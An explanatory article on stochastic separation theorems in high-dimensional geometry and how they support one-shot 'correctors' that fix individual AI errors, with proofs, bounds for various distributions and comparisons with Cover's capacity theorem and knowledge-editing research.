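# High-dimensional separation theorems and the limits of fixing AI failures one at a time

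## Model errors as points in a high-dimensional space

Stochastic separation theorems give the probability that a single flat boundary separates one point in a large random set from all the others. In a space of many dimensions, that probability can be close to one even when the set holds millions of points. The mathematicians Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin, then both at the University of Leicester, developed the theorems with several co-authors from 2016 onwards. Every artificial intelligence (AI) system makes some mistakes after its release, and they wanted to help its owner repair each one without disturbing what already works. If every situation the system meets corresponds to a point in space, a mistake is a point too, and a boundary that isolates that point gives the owner a way to treat the situation differently.

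*General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) states that once a simple formula separates an error from the known situations in which the system worked, "this error can be corrected forever without destroying the existing skills". The promise is limited to known situations because an engineer can check the formula only against situations on record, and the system will later encounter others.

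### Feature vectors and flat boundaries

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. For an image, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a label. Any list in between can serve as a feature vector, which represents the input as a point whose coordinates are the numbers in the list. Two numbers locate a point on a page and three locate a point in a room. Longer lists locate points in spaces with more dimensions, where lengths and angles are calculated in the same way.

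Real feature vectors are long. The pedestrian detector on which Gorban's group tested its ideas produces 4,096 numbers per image at a layer near the output (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020, *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*). A language model produces one vector per layer for every token, which is a word or fragment of a word. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the vector at the last token of the prompt. The engineer chooses the layer and position, and this choice determines which inputs end up close together. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016) requires only that the vector represent the system's state, not that it define the state completely. Two different situations can therefore have almost the same vector, and then no boundary in that space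 will separate them.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the feature vector x by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold c. This test is written w·x > c, where w is the list of weights. The points where the sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a "hyperplane" in more. A single artificial neuron computes the same kind of sum, so adding a linear classifier to a network takes little computation. *Undercurrent* (2026) reviews literature reporting that probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal vectors of language models, recover properties that the output text does not show.

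On a page, a straight line often can't separate an error from correctly handled cases. Suppose four such cases surround the error, one centimetre above, below, left and right of it. The error lies midway between the left and right cases, so any line with both of them on one side has the error on that side too. Two lines meeting at a sharp enough angle can always isolate the error, but Gorban and colleagues reject very sharp angles as fragile, because a small change in the weights can undo the separation.

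Surrounded errors are common in two dimensions. The same 2016 paper reports an experiment that scattered 10,000 random points in a square and drew a line through each one, at right angles to the point's direction from the centre. Typically, only four of the points had all the others on the inner side of their line. In a 30-dimensional cube, the same construction separated all but about eight of the points from the rest.

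Most methods for finding a separating boundary, when one exists, adjust the weights repeatedly. The Fisher discriminant, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, calculates them directly. It starts with the direction from the average of the correct cases to the error (or to the average of several errors). It then adjusts that direction using the covariances of the correct cases, which describe how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The adjustment gives less weight to directions in which the correct cases vary widely, because an unusual value there is weak evidence of an error.

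Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) compare the computation needed for two methods in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*. The Fisher discriminant takes work proportional to the number of stored cases, plus one matrix inversion that depends only on the length of the vectors. The support vector machine, a standard method that searches for a separating plane, takes work that in practice grows between the square and the cube of the number of cases.

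### Concentration of measure

The contrast between the square and the 30-dimensional cube comes from a group of effects called concentration of measure ("measure" is the general term for volume or probability). Two of them are enough here.

Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Shrinking a ball to a fraction r of its radius multiplies its volume by r once for every dimension, or by rⁿ in n dimensions. For r = 0.8, the smaller ball holds 64% of the original volume in 2 dimensions, 51% in 3, 11% in 10 and 0.0014% in 50. A point chosen at random from the 50-dimensional ball therefore almost certainly lies in the outer fifth of the radius.

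Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to each other. On a page, two random directions are as likely to meet at 10 degrees as at 90. In many dimensions the cosine of the angle between them is a sum of many small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√n. That puts the angle about 8 degrees away from a right angle in 50 dimensions, and less than one degree away in 4,096. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, give the standard bound for two random vectors x and y of length one:

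P(|x·y| < ε) ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−nε²/2)

With n = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the chance that the two directions are more than about 6 degrees from perpendicular is below three in a billion. With n = 50 and the same ε, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound gives no information.

Another way to picture the second effect is that, whichever point on a high-dimensional sphere we call the north pole, almost all of the surface lies near the corresponding equator. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin call this obvious but counter-intuitive in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018).

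In many dimensions, the error that a line could not isolate most likely sits near the surface of the cloud, with hardly any room for other points beyond it. A flat boundary can be placed just inside it, at right angles to its direction from the centre. Another point can lie beyond that boundary only if it is far from the centre in nearly the same direction, and random points seldom are. The separation theorems give the probability that a boundary like this isolates the error.

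Feature vectors do not meet the picture's assumption that points are spread evenly through a ball. Zhang (2026) explains in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* that images of one kind of object differ in a limited number of respects, such as pose, so their vectors gather near a low-dimensional surface inside the large space. Separability therefore depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions that the data effectively occupy, and using vectors of 4,096 numbers does not by itself guarantee it.

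### The corrector

Gorban and Tyukin propose using this geometry to build a device they call a corrector. *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) describes it most fully. The corrector sits outside a finished AI system, which they call the legacy system, and takes in that system's inputs, internal signals and outputs. A classifier separates situations with a high risk of error from normal ones, and a rule substitutes another decision when the risk is high. The corrector doesn't change the legacy system, so the owner can restore the original behavior by removing the corrector.

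Suppose a detector reports a litter bin as a pedestrian. An engineer stores the feature vector of that image, computes the Fisher discriminant between it and the vectors of correctly handled images, and adds a rule that cancels the alarm for anything beyond the boundary. This requires a label marking the report as an error. In the theory such labels are given, but in practice they come from human inspection, other AI systems or signs of failure in the outside world. Choosing a substitute decision is a separate problem, which is trivial for a yes-or-no detector but may take most of the effort for a system that writes text. The corrector in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) only approves or rejects a decision, and a rejection can serve as a signal to abstain.

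Google's Gemini language model now uses a similar arrangement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that take the model's internal vectors as input while it processes a prompt. When the score for a cyberattack request passes a threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing its answer. Unlike a one-shot corrector, these probes are trained by repeated adjustment on labelled prompts, and some are small neural networks with curved boundaries.

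The alternative is to retrain the system with the error included in the training data. Gorban and colleagues object that preserving the old skills requires the full training set, so fixing each error takes significant computing. Retraining may also introduce new errors or damage existing skills, and nobody knows in advance how likely such damage is. In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) add that a large system cannot be retrained immediately without interrupting its work. Sutton and colleagues note that retraining a language model may not even remove the false answer it was meant to fix.

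Avoiding the cost of retraining is a strong reason to use a corrector when there is one error to fix. Avoiding damage to existing skills is a weaker reason, because a corrector that acts at the wrong moment also damages a skill. With a corrector, though, the engineer can measure how often this happens on stored cases and can undo the change. Gorban and colleagues concede in their 2020 review that if a system makes too many mistakes, its correctors may conflict and retraining becomes necessary.

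Gorban and colleagues set four requirements for an ideal corrector in their 2018 paper on linear discriminants:

- It should be simple.
- It should not damage the skills of the legacy system in situations where that system works.
- It should learn quickly, without iteration.
- It should allow the correction of new mistakes without destroying earlier fixes.

To meet the last of these requirements, they propose a cascade, in which the system and its first corrector are treated as a new legacy system and given another corrector. The 2016 paper had a slightly different list, which included a requirement missing here, that the elements of the corrector "should be able to generalize". Without it, a device that recognises only one stored input could satisfy the whole list.

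### Selectivity and generalisation

Correctors are one kind of patch, meaning here any fix aimed at particular observed failures, such as a change to a few weights, a filter or a short round of extra training. A patch's usefulness depends on its selectivity, which is how rarely it acts on inputs it was not meant for, and its generalisation, which is how well it also fixes failures of the same kind that were not used to build it.

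A fix can be highly selective and still fail on slight variations of the same error. Suppose an email filter receives a fraudulent message that reads, "Your parcel is held, pay £2.99 to release it." If the filter blocks that exact text, it will almost never stop a genuine message, so its selectivity is nearly perfect, but it will miss the same message with the amount changed to £3.49. If it instead blocks every message containing the word "parcel", it will catch the new version but also block every genuine delivery notice that uses the word.

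Tyukin and colleagues express much the same pair as two probabilities for a new case: the probability that the corrector accepts a decision given that the decision was right, and the probability that it rejects a decision given that the decision was wrong. Keeping the two separate matters because overall accuracy can hide a corrector's failure to catch errors. If a system errs once in a thousand decisions, a corrector that never acts leaves 99.9% of decisions right but catches none of the errors.

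Researchers who edit facts in language models use a measure close to selectivity, which they call locality. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists it as one of three measures: reliability (the edited model gives the new answer to the exact prompt), locality (its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same) and generalisability (it also gives the new answer to prompts with the same meaning). *ROSE* (2026) applies the same three to models that handle images as well as text. Reliability is only the minimum, because an edited model can score high on it and still do badly on the other two.

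*KLOD* (2026) presents an editing method designed to protect locality, and its results illustrate the trade-off between locality and generalisation. On 500 test cases, the edited model gave the new answer to 99.6% of the exact prompts and 48% of the rephrased ones. Raising a threshold in the method increased the rate for rephrased prompts to 61.6% and left the rate for exact prompts unchanged. The model's general capability score fell from 62.11 before editing to 60.77 with the lower threshold and 57.65 with the higher one. That score is a rough sign of side effects and does not measure locality directly.

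A generalisation score also depends on what the tester counts as a failure of the same kind. Rephrasing a question is a mild variation. Kramár and colleagues tested a more demanding one, prompt length, and found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones.

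## Why one random point can be cut off by a plane

The simplest separation theorem concerns M points drawn independently and uniformly from a ball of radius one in n dimensions. One point stands for the error, and the other M − 1 stand for situations in which the system worked. Choose any distance r between 0 and 1, and place a plane (strictly, a hyperplane) at that distance from the centre, perpendicular to the direction of the error. Gorban and Tyukin prove that the error lies beyond the plane, and every other point on the near side, with a probability of at least

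1 − rⁿ − ½(M − 1)ρⁿ

where ρ is short for √(1 − r²).

### The proof

The plane isolates the error unless the error is too close to the centre to lie beyond the plane, or another point also lies beyond it.

The chance that the error is too close to the centre is rⁿ, because a ball of radius r holds that fraction of the volume.

The region beyond the plane is a cap, like the slice that a straight cut takes off an orange. We can bound its volume using a smaller ball of radius ρ, centred where the line from the original ball's centre to the error crosses the plane. By Pythagoras's theorem, the rim of the cap is exactly ρ from this new centre, and the rest of the cap is no further away. A point of the cap at height t, measured from the original centre along the error's direction, has a squared distance of at most 1 + r² − 2rt from the new centre. Since t is at least r, this is at most 1 − r² =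 ρ². The cap therefore fits inside the outer half of the smaller ball and holds at most ½ρⁿ of the original ball's volume.

Each of the other M − 1 points has at most that chance of landing in the cap. The chance that at least one of them does is at most the sum of the separate chances, ½(M − 1)ρⁿ. Subtracting both risks from 1 gives the theorem.

In 50 dimensions with r = 0.8, ρ is 0.6. The error lies too close to the centre about once in 70,000 draws. Each other point has a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻¹² of landing in the cap, so for a billion points the probabilities add up to at most 0.004. The error is therefore separable from a billion other points with a probability of about 0.996, the figure in Gorban and colleagues' 2016 paper.

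The engineer can choose r. Moving the plane outwards shrinks the cap but makes the error more likely to lie on the wrong side. In the same example, r = 0.835 is close to the best compromise and raises the guaranteed probability to about 0.9998.

The number of points the theorem can cover grows exponentially with the dimension. At r = 0.8, each extra dimension multiplies this number by 1/0.6, so ten extra dimensions multiply it by about 165. In two dimensions, the theorem's guaranteed probability is zero even for three points, whatever the value of r.

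½ρⁿ also limits the chance that a future input will trigger the corrector by mistake, provided that future inputs come from the same ball. The cap has a tiny volume but is wide. At r = 0.8, it includes every point on the ball's surface whose direction is within 37 degrees of the error's. A variant of the error with a slightly different feature vector will usually fall inside the cap too, so the corrector can generalise to it. An unrelated error will fall outside the cap because its direction is almost perpendicular to the original error's.

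The theorem also holds for an ellipsoid, which is a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. Stretching turns planes into planes and multiplies every volume by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The Fisher discriminant uses the covariances of the data to undo the stretch, so it can replace the perpendicular plane when the cloud of points is not round.

### Separating every point at once

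An engineer does not know in advance which situation will turn out to be an error, so it is useful to know whether every point can be isolated from all the rest. Any of the M points may now lie too close to the centre, and any of them may land in the cap of any other. Gorban and Tyukin's guarantee becomes

1 − Mrⁿ − ½M(M − 1)ρⁿ

In 100 dimensions, setting r to 1/√2 makes r and ρ equal, and 2.7 million points are then all separable from one another with a probability above 0.99. There are about 7.3 trillion ways to pick a point and another point that might fall in its cap. The chance of that happening is at most 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each pair, so the total risk is at most about 0.003.

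When every point can be isolated, none lies inside the convex hull of the others, the solid shape enclosed by an elastic skin stretched tightly around them. Gorban and Tyukin explain why this is plausible. In a plane, a fourth point can easily fall inside the triangle formed by three others. The n-dimensional equivalent of a triangle has n + 1 corners, and if its edges have limited length, its volume shrinks at least as fast as 1/n!, which is already about 1/3,600,000 for n = 10.

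These guarantees are cautious because they fix the plane's distance without regard to where the error lies. Suppose instead that the plane passes through the error, x. Another point y then lies on or beyond the plane only if x·y ≥ x·x, which happens only when x lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to y. This ball has a radius of at most ½, so it holds at most 1/2ⁿ of the volume. The chance that any of the other points lies on or beyond the plane is therefore at most (M − 1)/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for a billion points in 50 dimensions. By the same argument, about 100 trillion points in 100 dimensions are all separable from one another with a probability above 0.99. But a plane through the error leaves no margin, so a slight change in the input can move the error to the wrong side. In practice an engineer would place the plane a little closer to the centre.

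### Simulations with cubes and Gaussians

The 2016 experiment with 10,000 points in a square and in a 30-dimensional cube also included cubes of 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. To see whether the shape of the cloud matters, Gorban and colleagues ran the same test on points from a Gaussian (normal) distribution, which thin out with distance from the centre, and repeated it 50 times for each dimension. The table gives the median share of points that the perpendicular plane separated from all the others, alongside the share that their theorem guarantees for a ball.

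| Dimensions | Ball (guaranteed) | Cube (measured) | Gaussian (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 41.0% | 27.4% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 94.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.2% |

In 5 and 10 dimensions, the test separated points from the cube and the Gaussian less often than the theorem guarantees for a ball. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only balls and ellipsoids. The shape still matters in 20 dimensions, where 23% of the Gaussian points failed the test, compared with 5% of the cube's points. By 30 dimensions the difference has almost disappeared. The measured shares of separable points are minimums, since a point that fails with this plane may still be separable by another.

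The proven guarantees for cubes are much weaker than these results. For one point in a unit cube, Gorban and Tyukin's simplified lower bound on the probability of separation is 1 − 3M exp(−nσ⁴/2), where M is the number of points, n is the dimension, and σ² is a lower bound on the variance of the coordinates. For uniformly distributed points, σ² is 1/12, so with 20,000 points the bound is positive only when the dimension exceeds about 3,170. In their simulations with samples of that size, separation was far more common than the formula implies, and they describe their estimates as "far from being optimal". *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer* (Sidorov and Zolotykh, 2020) improved some of the earlier estimates for points distributed uniformly between two concentric spheres.

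These clouds are all artificial, and their coordinates are independent or nearly so. Whether real feature vectors behave similarly depends on conditions that the simulations don't test.

### Adding a second neuron

If a few correctly handled cases land in the cap, a second neuron can exclude them. Gorban and colleagues propose a corrector that acts only when both neurons respond. They make the second neuron's weights perpendicular to the first's, which avoids fragile sharp angles between the boundaries.

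The second neuron does not use the first neuron's direction, so it works in n − 1 dimensions. If the cap contains at most n − 1 intruders, they and the error make at most n points. Unless these points line up in a special way, they are the corners of a figure like a triangle or a pyramid, and a plane can cut off any corner, including the error. The pair of neurons fails only if there are at least n intruders, whereas a single neuron fails if there is even one.

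Adding a second neuron helps a lot when the error lies relatively close to the centre. Suppose an error in 30 dimensions lies at 0.8 of the radius, among ten million other points. The average number of intruders is at most 1.1 by the cap limit, so one neuron is only guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.33. Two neurons are almost certain to succeed, because 30 or more intruders are extremely unlikely.

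Gorban and Tyukin give a more extreme example, with 7 × 10¹⁶ points in 100 dimensions and the first plane at r = 1/√2. The cap may then contain about 31 intruders on average, yet two neurons fail with a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The example overstates the need for a second neuron, because a single plane through the error itself fails with a probability below 10⁻¹³ for the same set, by the 1/2ⁿ argument. The second neuron is most useful for the few errors that lie unusually close to the centre, since any plane that cuts off such an error must also pass close to the centre.

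### Earlier work on random points

Mathematicians had studied convex hulls of random points for decades before Gorban and Tyukin applied them to AI errors. *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) examined random points in convex position, where every point is a corner of the hull.

If the dimension n stays fixed while the number of random points N grows, most points end up inside the hull. For Gaussian points, the number of corners grows only like (log N)^((n − 1)/2), a classical result that Donoho and Tanner (2005) cite in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*. In a plane, that is the square root of log N.

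The opposite happens when the dimension grows along with the number of points. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) considers Gaussian clouds in which the dimension is a fixed fraction of the number of points. When both are large, every point is a corner of the hull, and the straight line between a typical pair of points lies on the hull's surface. The same is true of typical groups of three or more points, up to a sharp threshold in group size at which the low-dimensional behavior returns.

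The proof of this threshold requires Gaussian randomness. Donoho and Tanner tested whether it also holds for other distributions by solving nearly three million optimisation problems, whose success or failure depends on the same geometry. They used eight kinds of non-Gaussian random matrix, some containing only zeros and ones. The thresholds appeared in almost the same places as in the Gaussian case, and the small discrepancies shrank as the problems grew. They left open exactly which distributions share the threshold.

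In 2016 and 2017, Gorban and Tyukin showed that the separating plane can be found with a formula, without a search. In their 2018 paper on linear discriminants, Gorban and colleagues describe Donoho and Tanner's findings as three surprises and their own as the fourth, which is that the Fisher discriminant is enough to separate the point. Their theorems also allow the number of points to grow exponentially with the dimension. A formula for the boundary is more useful for repairing a working system than a proof that some boundary exists.

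### Cover's limit on arbitrary labels

A much older theorem seems at first to contradict all this. The information theorist Thomas Cover published it in 1965, after setting it out in a report for the US Air Force. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many ways of labelling N points as positive or negative a flat boundary can reproduce. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings. If the boundary passes through the origin and no n of the points are linearly dependent, the number that it can reproduce is

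C(N, n) = 2 × [C(N − 1 over 0) + C(N − 1 over 1) + … + C(N − 1 over n − 1)]

where "C(a over b)" is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. A boundary with a free threshold, like that of a corrector, counts as having one extra dimension.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Suppose a boundary can reproduce C(N, n) labellings of the first N points. If a boundary that reproduces one of these labellings can also pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, n − 1) of the labellings extend in two ways. Hence C(N + 1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n − 1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

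Cover's formula with a free threshold shows that a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four points on a page. If the points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings are those that put opposite corners together, so a line can still isolate any single point. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the two impossible labellings are those that isolate the inner point. The formula counts the achievable labellings without identifying them, but a corrector depends on particular ones.

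When the number of points N is exactly twice the number of adjustable weights n, a boundary can reproduce half of all labellings. For large n, the share of random labellings that are separable drops from almost all to almost none as N goes from slightly below 2n to slightly above it. Cover therefore calls 2n the separating capacity. For the pedestrian detector's vectors of 4,096 numbers, this capacity is about 8,200 points.

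Low-dimensional structure in the data can reduce this capacity sharply. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theory to data made of several low-dimensional pieces. The capacity becomes twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If vectors of 4,096 numbers all lay in flat 50-dimensional pieces, the capacity would be 100 points. Curved pieces can span more directions than their own dimension, so the capacity can be higher.

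The two theorems are compatible because they concern different labellings. A plane in 100 dimensions can divide 2.7 million points in about 10⁴⁸⁵ ways, a negligible fraction of all possible labellings, whose number has more than 800,000 digits. But only 2.7 million labellings mark a single point as the error, and for points in a ball, planes can very likely produce all of them. Specifying one point among 2.7 million takes about 21 yes-or-no choices, while specifying an arbitrary subset takes 2.7 million independent choices, too many for a plane with 101 adjustable numbers to encode.

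Cover also found that fitting the existing labels does little to determine the labels of new points. He called a new point ambiguous if one boundary that fits the existing labels puts it on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. With random labels and fewer than 2n points, almost every new point is ambiguous when n is large. With 10n points, about one in nine new points is still ambiguous. His analysis doesn't account for points with the same label clustering together, as errors with a common cause may well do.

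### One corrector for many unrelated errors

The same geometry limits how many unrelated errors one corrector can handle. Suppose k errors lie at distance 1 from the centre, in directions perpendicular to each other. The plane that passes through all of them and is perpendicular to their average direction lies 1/√k from the centre. That distance is 1 for one error, 0.1 for 100 errors and about 0.03 for 1,000. As the plane moves towards the centre, more correct cases lie beyond it.

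In 4,096 dimensions, a random correct case typically extends only 1/64 in the direction perpendicular to the plane. With 100 errors, the plane is more than six times as far out, and it would be unlikely to cut off even one of a million correct cases. With 1,000 errors, it is only twice as far out, and about 2% of the correct cases lie beyond it. These figures assume that the data fill all 4,096 dimensions. If the data effectively occupy only 50, a plane through ten unrelated errors cuts off about 1% of the correct cases.

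Searching for the best plane, instead of simply facing the average, improves these numbers but doesn't remove the limit. Donoho and Tanner's 2005 results give the size of the groups that some plane can cut off from a Gaussian cloud of N points in n dimensions. When both numbers are large and N grows more slowly than exponentially, almost every group is separable up to a size of about

n / (2 log(N/n))

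where the logarithm is natural. For a million points in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 370. To guarantee that every group is separable, including one picked by an opponent, the size must be smaller by a further factor of about 2.7, or roughly 140. Larger groups may still be separable if their members resemble one another, because a plane facing them does not have to move so close to the centre.

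Separate correctors avoid most of this difficulty. Each has its own plane far from the centre, and the risks of mistaken triggering only add up. With ten unrelated errors and a billion correct cases in a 50-dimensional ball, a single plane for all the errors would also cut off roughly ten million correct cases. Ten separate planes, each at r = 0.835, would have a probability above 0.998 of isolating every error without cutting off any correct case.

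The number of correctors grows with the number of unrelated errors. Gorban and colleagues (2018) therefore recommend sorting errors into clusters before building correctors, so that one plane can handle several similar errors. Their 2016 paper proves that some combination of neurons can separate any two finite sets with no point in common, but the proof sets no useful limit on how many neurons this takes. Covering a whole region of possible errors, including those not yet seen, may require many more correctors than isolating the errors already recorded.

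## When real data meets the conditions of the theorems

Feature vectors do not fill a ball evenly, so the theorems need a condition that real data could plausibly meet. Gorban, Tyukin and their co-authors use the same separating plane as in the uniform case, but they replace the assumption of an even spread with a limit on how much probability a small region can hold.

### Fisher separability and the excluded volume

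Suppose an engineer has centred the data on its average and whitened it, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance. A point x is then Fisher separable from a point y, with a threshold α between 0 and 1, if

α(x·x) > x·y

The test uses the perpendicular plane from the uniform case, placed a fraction α of the way from the centre to x. It succeeds if y lies on the same side of the plane as the centre. The plane passes through x when α = 1, while α = 0.8 leaves a fifth of the distance from the centre to x as a margin for variants of the error.

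The 1/2ⁿ argument for a plane through the error extends to other values of α. For a given y, reversing the inequality and completing the square shows that x fails the test if

‖x − y/(2α)‖ ≤ ‖y‖/(2α)

where ‖y‖ is the length of y. The failing positions therefore fill a ball of radius ‖y‖/(2α), known as the excluded volume. If y lies in the unit ball, this radius is at most 1/(2α), and the excluded ball takes up at most 1/(2α)ⁿ of the unit ball. As long as α is above ½, that fraction shrinks exponentially with n. An error drawn evenly from the unit ball is separable from N stored cases with a probability of at least 1 − N/(2α)ⁿ.

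For α = 0.8 and a million stored cases in 30 dimensions, the excluded balls may fill as much as 75% of the unit ball. The theorem then guarantees only a 25% chance of success, which is nearly useless. In 60 dimensions, the excluded balls fill less than a millionth of the unit ball.

This argument requires only the error to be random. The stored cases can lie anywhere in the ball, in clusters or along a line, as long as their positions are fixed before the error is drawn. Gorban and colleagues emphasise this in their 2018 paper because operational data are almost never independent draws from one distribution. They thank the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton for pointing out how far real data streams are from that ideal.

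The error's distribution can be uneven too. Suppose its density never exceeds 1/rⁿ times that of an even spread, for some r between 1/(2α) and 1. The chance that the error lands in any one excluded ball is then at most 1/(2rα)ⁿ, which still shrinks exponentially as the dimension n grows. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* gives an example with α = 0.8 and r = 0.75. In 100 dimensions, the density can be three trillion times that of an even spread in places, and the error is still separable from 828,180 stored cases with a probability of 99%. In 50 dimensions, the same settings allow only 91 cases, compared with about 160 million for an even spread.

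### Dense lumps and smeared absolute continuity

Some limit on density is necessary because the argument infers a small probability from a small volume, and a dense lump of data can have a small volume but a large probability. Suppose one error in ten falls in a lump of radius 0.05 whose middle is 0.9 from the centre of the unit ball, and that the lump also contains a correctly handled case. The plane for α = 0.8 is at least 0.17 from the error, on the side nearer the centre. The correct case is at most 0.1 from the error, so it always falls on the error's side of the plane. In 60 dimensions, the lump takes up about 10⁻⁷⁸ of the ball's volume, yet one error in ten still fails the test, and adding more dimensions does not help.

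Gorban and colleagues exclude such lumps with a condition they call smeared absolute continuity, or SmAC. Ordinary absolute continuity means that a set with no volume has no probability. The smeared version extends this to sets with very little volume. It requires constants A > 0, B between 0 and 1, and C > 0, which may not depend on the number of points or dimensions. For every convex region S with at most Aⁿ of the unit ball's volume, and for any positions of the other points, each point x must satisfy

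P(x is in the unit ball but outside S) ≥ 1 − CBⁿ

In other words, no convex region of exponentially small volume may hold more than an exponentially small share of the probability.

The condition refers to convex regions because a plane can separate a point from the others unless the point lies in their convex hull. Bárány and Füredi showed that the convex hull of a moderately exponential number of points in the ball has exponentially small volume. Under SmAC, a point therefore has an exponentially small chance of lying in that hull. So for some constants a and b, it is very likely that every one of up to abⁿ points can be separated from the rest.

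This theorem applies to a wide class of distributions, and Gorban and colleagues offer it as an answer to Donoho and Tanner's question about which distributions behave like Gaussian clouds. However, its constant b never exceeds 1.05 and a never exceeds 1, so it covers at most 131 points in 100 dimensions. It also guarantees only that some separating plane exists, and the Fisher formula may not give that plane.

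SmAC is a demanding condition because it must hold wherever the other points lie. Suppose a detector handles one video frame correctly and makes an error on the next. Once we know the first frame's vector, the second frame's vector is almost certain to lie in a tiny ball around it. That ball is convex and has very little volume but contains nearly all the probability, so the condition fails.

### Bounds for particular distributions

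Stronger assumptions give more useful numbers. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk worked them out with Gorban and Tyukin in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*. The table shows how many independent points there can be with a guaranteed 99% probability that they are all Fisher separable from one another, for α = 1.

| Distribution | 50 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 200 dimensions |
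|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Uniform in a cube | 11,578 | 1.3 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Standard normal | 2,075 | 14 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Multivariate exponential | 249 | 203,805 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

Long tails reduce the guaranteed number of points because a point far from the centre has a large excluded ball. Requiring a margin (α < 1) also reduces it. For the normal distribution in 100 dimensions, the guarantee falls from 14 million points at α = 1 to 93,806 at α = 0.8 and 794 at α = 0.6.

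The normal and exponential distributions belong to a broad family called log-concave, in which the logarithm of the density is a concave function. These distributions have a single peak and tails that shrink at least exponentially. For the family as a whole, the guaranteed number of points grows only like exp(b√n), where b is a constant. Grechuk and his co-authors show with a counterexample that the power of n cannot be raised. Their example uses vectors with independent coordinates that follow a two-sided exponential distribution with variance 1. The squared length of such a vector is about n, so one coordinate larger than √n can outweigh all the others combined. Two vectors that are both very large in the same coordinate often fail the test, and the chance of drawing such a pair shrinks only like exp(−c√n), for some constant c.

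The number of separable points again grows exponentially with the dimension n for strongly log-concave distributions, whose tails are at least as thin as those of some normal distribution. A parameter γ, equal to 1 for the standard normal, measures how strongly log-concave a distribution is. In 200 dimensions, a general bound for these distributions guarantees separation for 1.8 billion points when γ = 1, 12 million when γ = 0.8 and 92,783 when γ = 0.6.

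Real data often look more like a mixture of several clouds. Grechuk and his co-authors prove a bound for mixtures of strongly log-concave clouds, provided that the distance from each cloud's centre to the overall centre is less than α times the average length of the vectors in every cloud. With α = 0.8, the spread within each cloud must account for more than 36% of its vectors' average squared length. Tight clusters far from the overall centre don't meet this condition and need the separate theorems for clustered data.

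The improvement is largest for distributions with independent coordinates. For 20,000 points drawn uniformly from a cube, Gorban and Tyukin's earlier formula gave no guarantee of separating a single point from the rest until the dimension passed about 3,170. With the new bound, 53 dimensions are enough to separate all the points from one another with 99% probability. If we know only that the coordinates are independent, with means at the cube's center and the same variance as uniform coordinates, 306 dimensions are enough.

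"Optimal" has a precise meaning here. Let p be the chance that two independent draws from a known distribution fail the test. Among M points there are M(M − 1) ordered pairs, so the average number of failing pairs is exactly M(M − 1)p. It stays below a chosen limit δ if and only if

M < ½ + √(¼ + δ/p)

For the ball and the normal distribution, Grechuk and his co-authors calculate p exactly, so nobody can improve the bound on this average. When they know only the family of distributions, they report exponents within a factor of two of the best possible, so a guarantee may require up to twice as many dimensions as the data need. Real feature vectors may not belong to any of these families, so these results may not apply to them.

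### Measuring intrinsic dimension

An engineer can also estimate p directly by drawing many pairs of feature vectors and counting how many fail. Sutton and colleagues use this probability to define the intrinsic dimension of a distribution D:

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ)

Here x and y are independent draws from D, ⟨x − y, y⟩ is the dot product of x − y with y, and δ now stands for a threshold. With δ = 0, the condition means that y is not separable from x with α = 1. In a uniform ball of n dimensions, this happens with probability exactly 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the formula returns n. For real data, the formula returns the dimension of the uniform ball in which separation fails at the same rate.

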